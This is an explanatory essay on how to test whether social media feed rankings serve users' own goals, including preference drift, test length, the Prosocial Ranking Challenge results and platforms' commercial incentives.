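| Measure | She learns the guitar | She watches more clips and regrets it | She watches more clips and no longer minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-feed ratings | Mixed, since exercises are dull | High | High |
| Regret about the week | Low | High | Low |
| Well-being scale | Little change | Little change | Little change |
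| Visits in the third month | More or fewer | More | More |
| Songs she can play | Three | None | None |

Measuring regret identifies the middle case, but only comparing outcomes with her goal ranks the Ruth who plays guitar above the Ruth who no longer minds. Judging by the goal alone would also count against a Ruth who gave up the guitar because she had discovered singing and loved it, so a test needs her later judgement too.

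### Two judgements of the same feed

In a sound test, researchers would first ask people, outside the feed, what they want from it over the next few months, how much they value different ways of spending time there, and which changes in themselves they would welcome. They would then randomly assign people to the usual feed or the new one. This makes the groups alike on average, so an election or a cold winter should affect both equally.

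Participants in these tests should not be able to tell which group they are in. Stray and colleagues note in their 2022 synthesis that user controls with no real effect can make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice large effects of controls that work. *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making* describes a 14-day randomised experiment that asked Chinese undergraduates to switch from personalised feeds to chronological or similar ones, with perceived autonomy as one outcome. A participant who knows that she has switched from a personalised feed may feel more autonomous for that reason alone.

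Blinding doesn't solve the problem when a feed changes the standards people judge it by. Suppose everyone in a trial starts out valuing an hour of guitar lessons at 3 and an hour of outrage clips at −2. In the final month, people with the usual feed average 4 hours of lessons and 6 hours of clips. People with the new feed average 2 hours of lessons and 10 hours of clips, and they now value an hour of lessons at 1 and an hour of clips at 2.

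| Whose standards | Month with usual feed | Month with new feed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the trial | 0 | −14 |
| Usual-feed group, afterwards | 0 | −14 |
| New-feed group, afterwards | 16 | 22 |

A company that surveyed people only at the end would compare the new feed's 22 with the usual feed's 0 and launch the new feed. But the new-feed group would also rate the usual feed's month at 16, so 16 of those 22 points come from the change in their standards. By the standards everyone held at the start, the new feed is 14 points worse.

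Researchers can look for such a change by asking both groups to rate the same posts at the start and at the end. If the ratings change more in one group than in the other, the feed has probably altered how people judge. Researchers can also show each person a summary of a typical month on the other feed and ask which month they would rather have had.

When the earlier and later judgements agree, the result is fairly easy to interpret. When they conflict, users' answers about which changes they would welcome help. If Ruth said at the start that she would be glad to discover other kinds of music, her later love of singing counts in the feed's favour. If she said that she didn't want to become someone who enjoys outrage clips, her later approval of them counts for much less. For changes that nobody thought to ask about, the researchers should report both judgements, since averaging them would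 hide the disagreement.

### How long to wait

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities know about long-run effects. On social media, a ranking change can take about a month to produce half of its eventual effect on the number of daily visitors. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially at this rate, a one-week test captures 15% of it, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%. Typical tests last between three days and three months, and a review of 13 organisations found that most lasted two weeks or less.

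The recommender also keeps learning during a test. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and time to sleep. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of users and ended for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed.

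The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a reminder. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% during the campaign, and use remained higher for several weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos. When these people responded to the reminders, it raised its estimate of their interest and began showing them more celebrity content.

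This was a failure by the campaign's aim, but the researchers also describe it as a better match between people and videos. We can't tell from usage data which description is right, because a viewer might be delighted to find the celebrities and still wish she had gone to bed. If the platform had asked people beforehand when they wanted to be asleep, it could have compared the extra viewing with their answers.

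A trial should therefore continue to follow people after the new ranking is switched off, including those who have left the platform. What people were using before also matters. Gauthier and colleagues found on X that switching an algorithm off does not necessarily undo the effects of switching it on.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of alternative rankings so far is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared five rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. Three of the rankers won a peer-reviewed competition, and the organisers chose the other two:

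- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, moral outrage and the like.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable.
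- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

A browser extension sent the posts in each person's feed to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order or with posts added or removed. Every feed, including the control group's, took the same half second on the server, so a delay couldn't reveal which group someone was in. The sample was 9,386 people who had kept the extension for at least a week. They completed surveys when they joined, again before the election, and again before the inauguration in January.

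The table shows differences from the control group. Survey outcomes are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day on a desktop computer. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | User experience | Well-being | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | +0.003 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** |
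| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | +0.013 | **−0.46** | **+0.36** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | +0.06 | **−0.51** |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | −0.016 | **−0.38** | +0.19 |
| All five | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | −0.003 | **−0.37** | **+0.32** |

Polarisation here means the difference between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one. On a 100-degree scale, that gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. The result is fragile because the change in warmth alone isn't significant at the 5% level, although the change in an index that combines it with a question about friendships is. The trial also had ten primary outcomes, and testing ten unrelated outcomes would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40% of the time. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and an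 earlier ten-day experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), also found a reduction, of 2.1 degrees.

Users' scores on the experience index, however, got slightly worse overall, mainly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. The index combines users' answers about whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. Both rankers added posts from sources that users hadn't chosen to follow. Stray and colleagues suggest that these posts may have been unpleasant or may have displaced posts that people valued. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team adds in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it had no proper cycle of user testing for the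 rankers.

Being better informed could also explain a worse score, since someone who reads more news will see more that is bad for the world. But people in the trial did not become better at telling true headlines from false ones, even with Add News. There was also no significant effect on empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Answers to a weekly question in the feed about whether reading the platform made people angry, sad or disgusted showed no effect, possibly because few people responded.

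The rankers had no clear effect on well-being, and the margin of error runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations, so a larger average benefit is unlikely. But nobody designed these rankers to serve users' own goals, and the researchers did not record those goals, so a ranker built to serve Ruth's guitar goal might do better or worse.

The trial could also have missed effects because it didn't change feeds on phones, where most people mainly use social media, and because only 3,739 people completed the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, which helps keep the groups comparable, but those who stayed may differ from those who left. An experiment on individual feeds can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's ranking and creators began writing for the new one.

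### Other trials

Most other experiments have been much shorter. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues captured feeds at a single point in time, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested their value sliders in single sessions, and the Compass field study lasted ten days.

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, researchers controlled the ranking on a live platform. An algorithm that gave less weight to politically extreme users reduced exposure to emotional and moralised content about political groups and gave people a more accurate picture of what others consider normal in political discussion. It did not reduce their enjoyment of the platform. Like the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, this experiment tested an idea of what is good for public debate that users may not share.

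The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues dealt more directly with users' own ideals. People who received an article chosen for their ideal preferences rated their time as better spent than people who received one chosen for their actual preferences (4.26 versus 3.87 on a seven-point scale). Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen to, so the difference doesn't come from who clicked. But the experiment covered only one article in one sitting, which left no time for readers' standards to change.

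Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, recorded people's preferences before giving them recommendations, as a test of changing preferences requires. People chose options worth more by those recorded preferences when the algorithm served only their interests than when it was biased. This is good evidence that the ranking affects how well people choose by their own standards. However, the study used a laboratory-style choice task and didn't test how months of recommendations affect those standards.

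### What a better feed costs the platform

Ranking by quality or survey answers usually means showing people fewer of the items they are most likely to click. The resulting loss of engagement can be small and temporary, as it was when YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos. YouTube made an earlier and larger change in 2012, when it switched from maximising clicks to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose.

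Such reversals are unusual. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time, and Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. *Evaluating for the Long Term* suggests that published accounts exaggerate how common reversals are, because reversals make better stories. But it lists changes to content quality among the exceptions. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, people spent less time on it at first and more after a year. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

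Companies run thousands of tests a year and assume that short-run gains will last. This assumption works well for most changes but is least reliable for changes in quality. Long experiments would help, but Sigerson and colleagues found that few platforms have run enough of them to learn which short-run measures predict long-run results.

There is less evidence for survey signals than for quality signals. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but other survey questions did not, and there was no clear public evidence of the link. A correlation could arise because people with more free time both enjoy the platform more and visit it more often. Experiments show that using such signals changes what people see. Facebook found that adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political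 posts cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test. Using taps on the small X in the corner of a post to predict dislikes raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%.

Even if better service is proven to increase retention, a company has a reason to improve the feed only as far as doing so brings people back. That gives it no reason to help Ruth finish with the app sooner. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that the commercial effect can also differ between platforms. The same ranker that reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day increased time on X by 0.48. Stray and colleagues infer that existing rankings don't always balance business and social benefit as well as they could, so some improvements may not hurt the business. Their pooled figures for time call for caution, because they are almost identical to the figures for the two bridging rankers alone, which started about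 a month before the others. Diverse Approval, for example, reduced time on X by half a minute.

A subscription service may have more to gain than one that sells advertisements. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, people shown recommendations based on ideal preferences clicked less but were willing to pay 19% more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again. What people say they would pay after one article is weak evidence of what they would pay every month. Schleef found that people were willing to pay for better recommendations, although the amounts varied widely. An earlier version of the paper reported that people underestimated how much they would benefit. If so, a company that built a better ranker might struggle to charge what it was worth to its users.

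Companies also have reasons to care about quality besides retention, including pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press, and the views of their own staff. But platforms may hesitate to adopt an algorithm that threatens their business model, according to *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, the University of Copenhagen's summary of an experiment with alternative feeds.

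Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are trying to avoid this obstacle through GreenEarth, a project to build open-source recommenders for Bluesky. Bluesky is a social network where people can use feeds made by outside developers. These developers don't have to protect the network's revenue, but they do have to persuade people to switch to a feed whose benefits may take months to appear.
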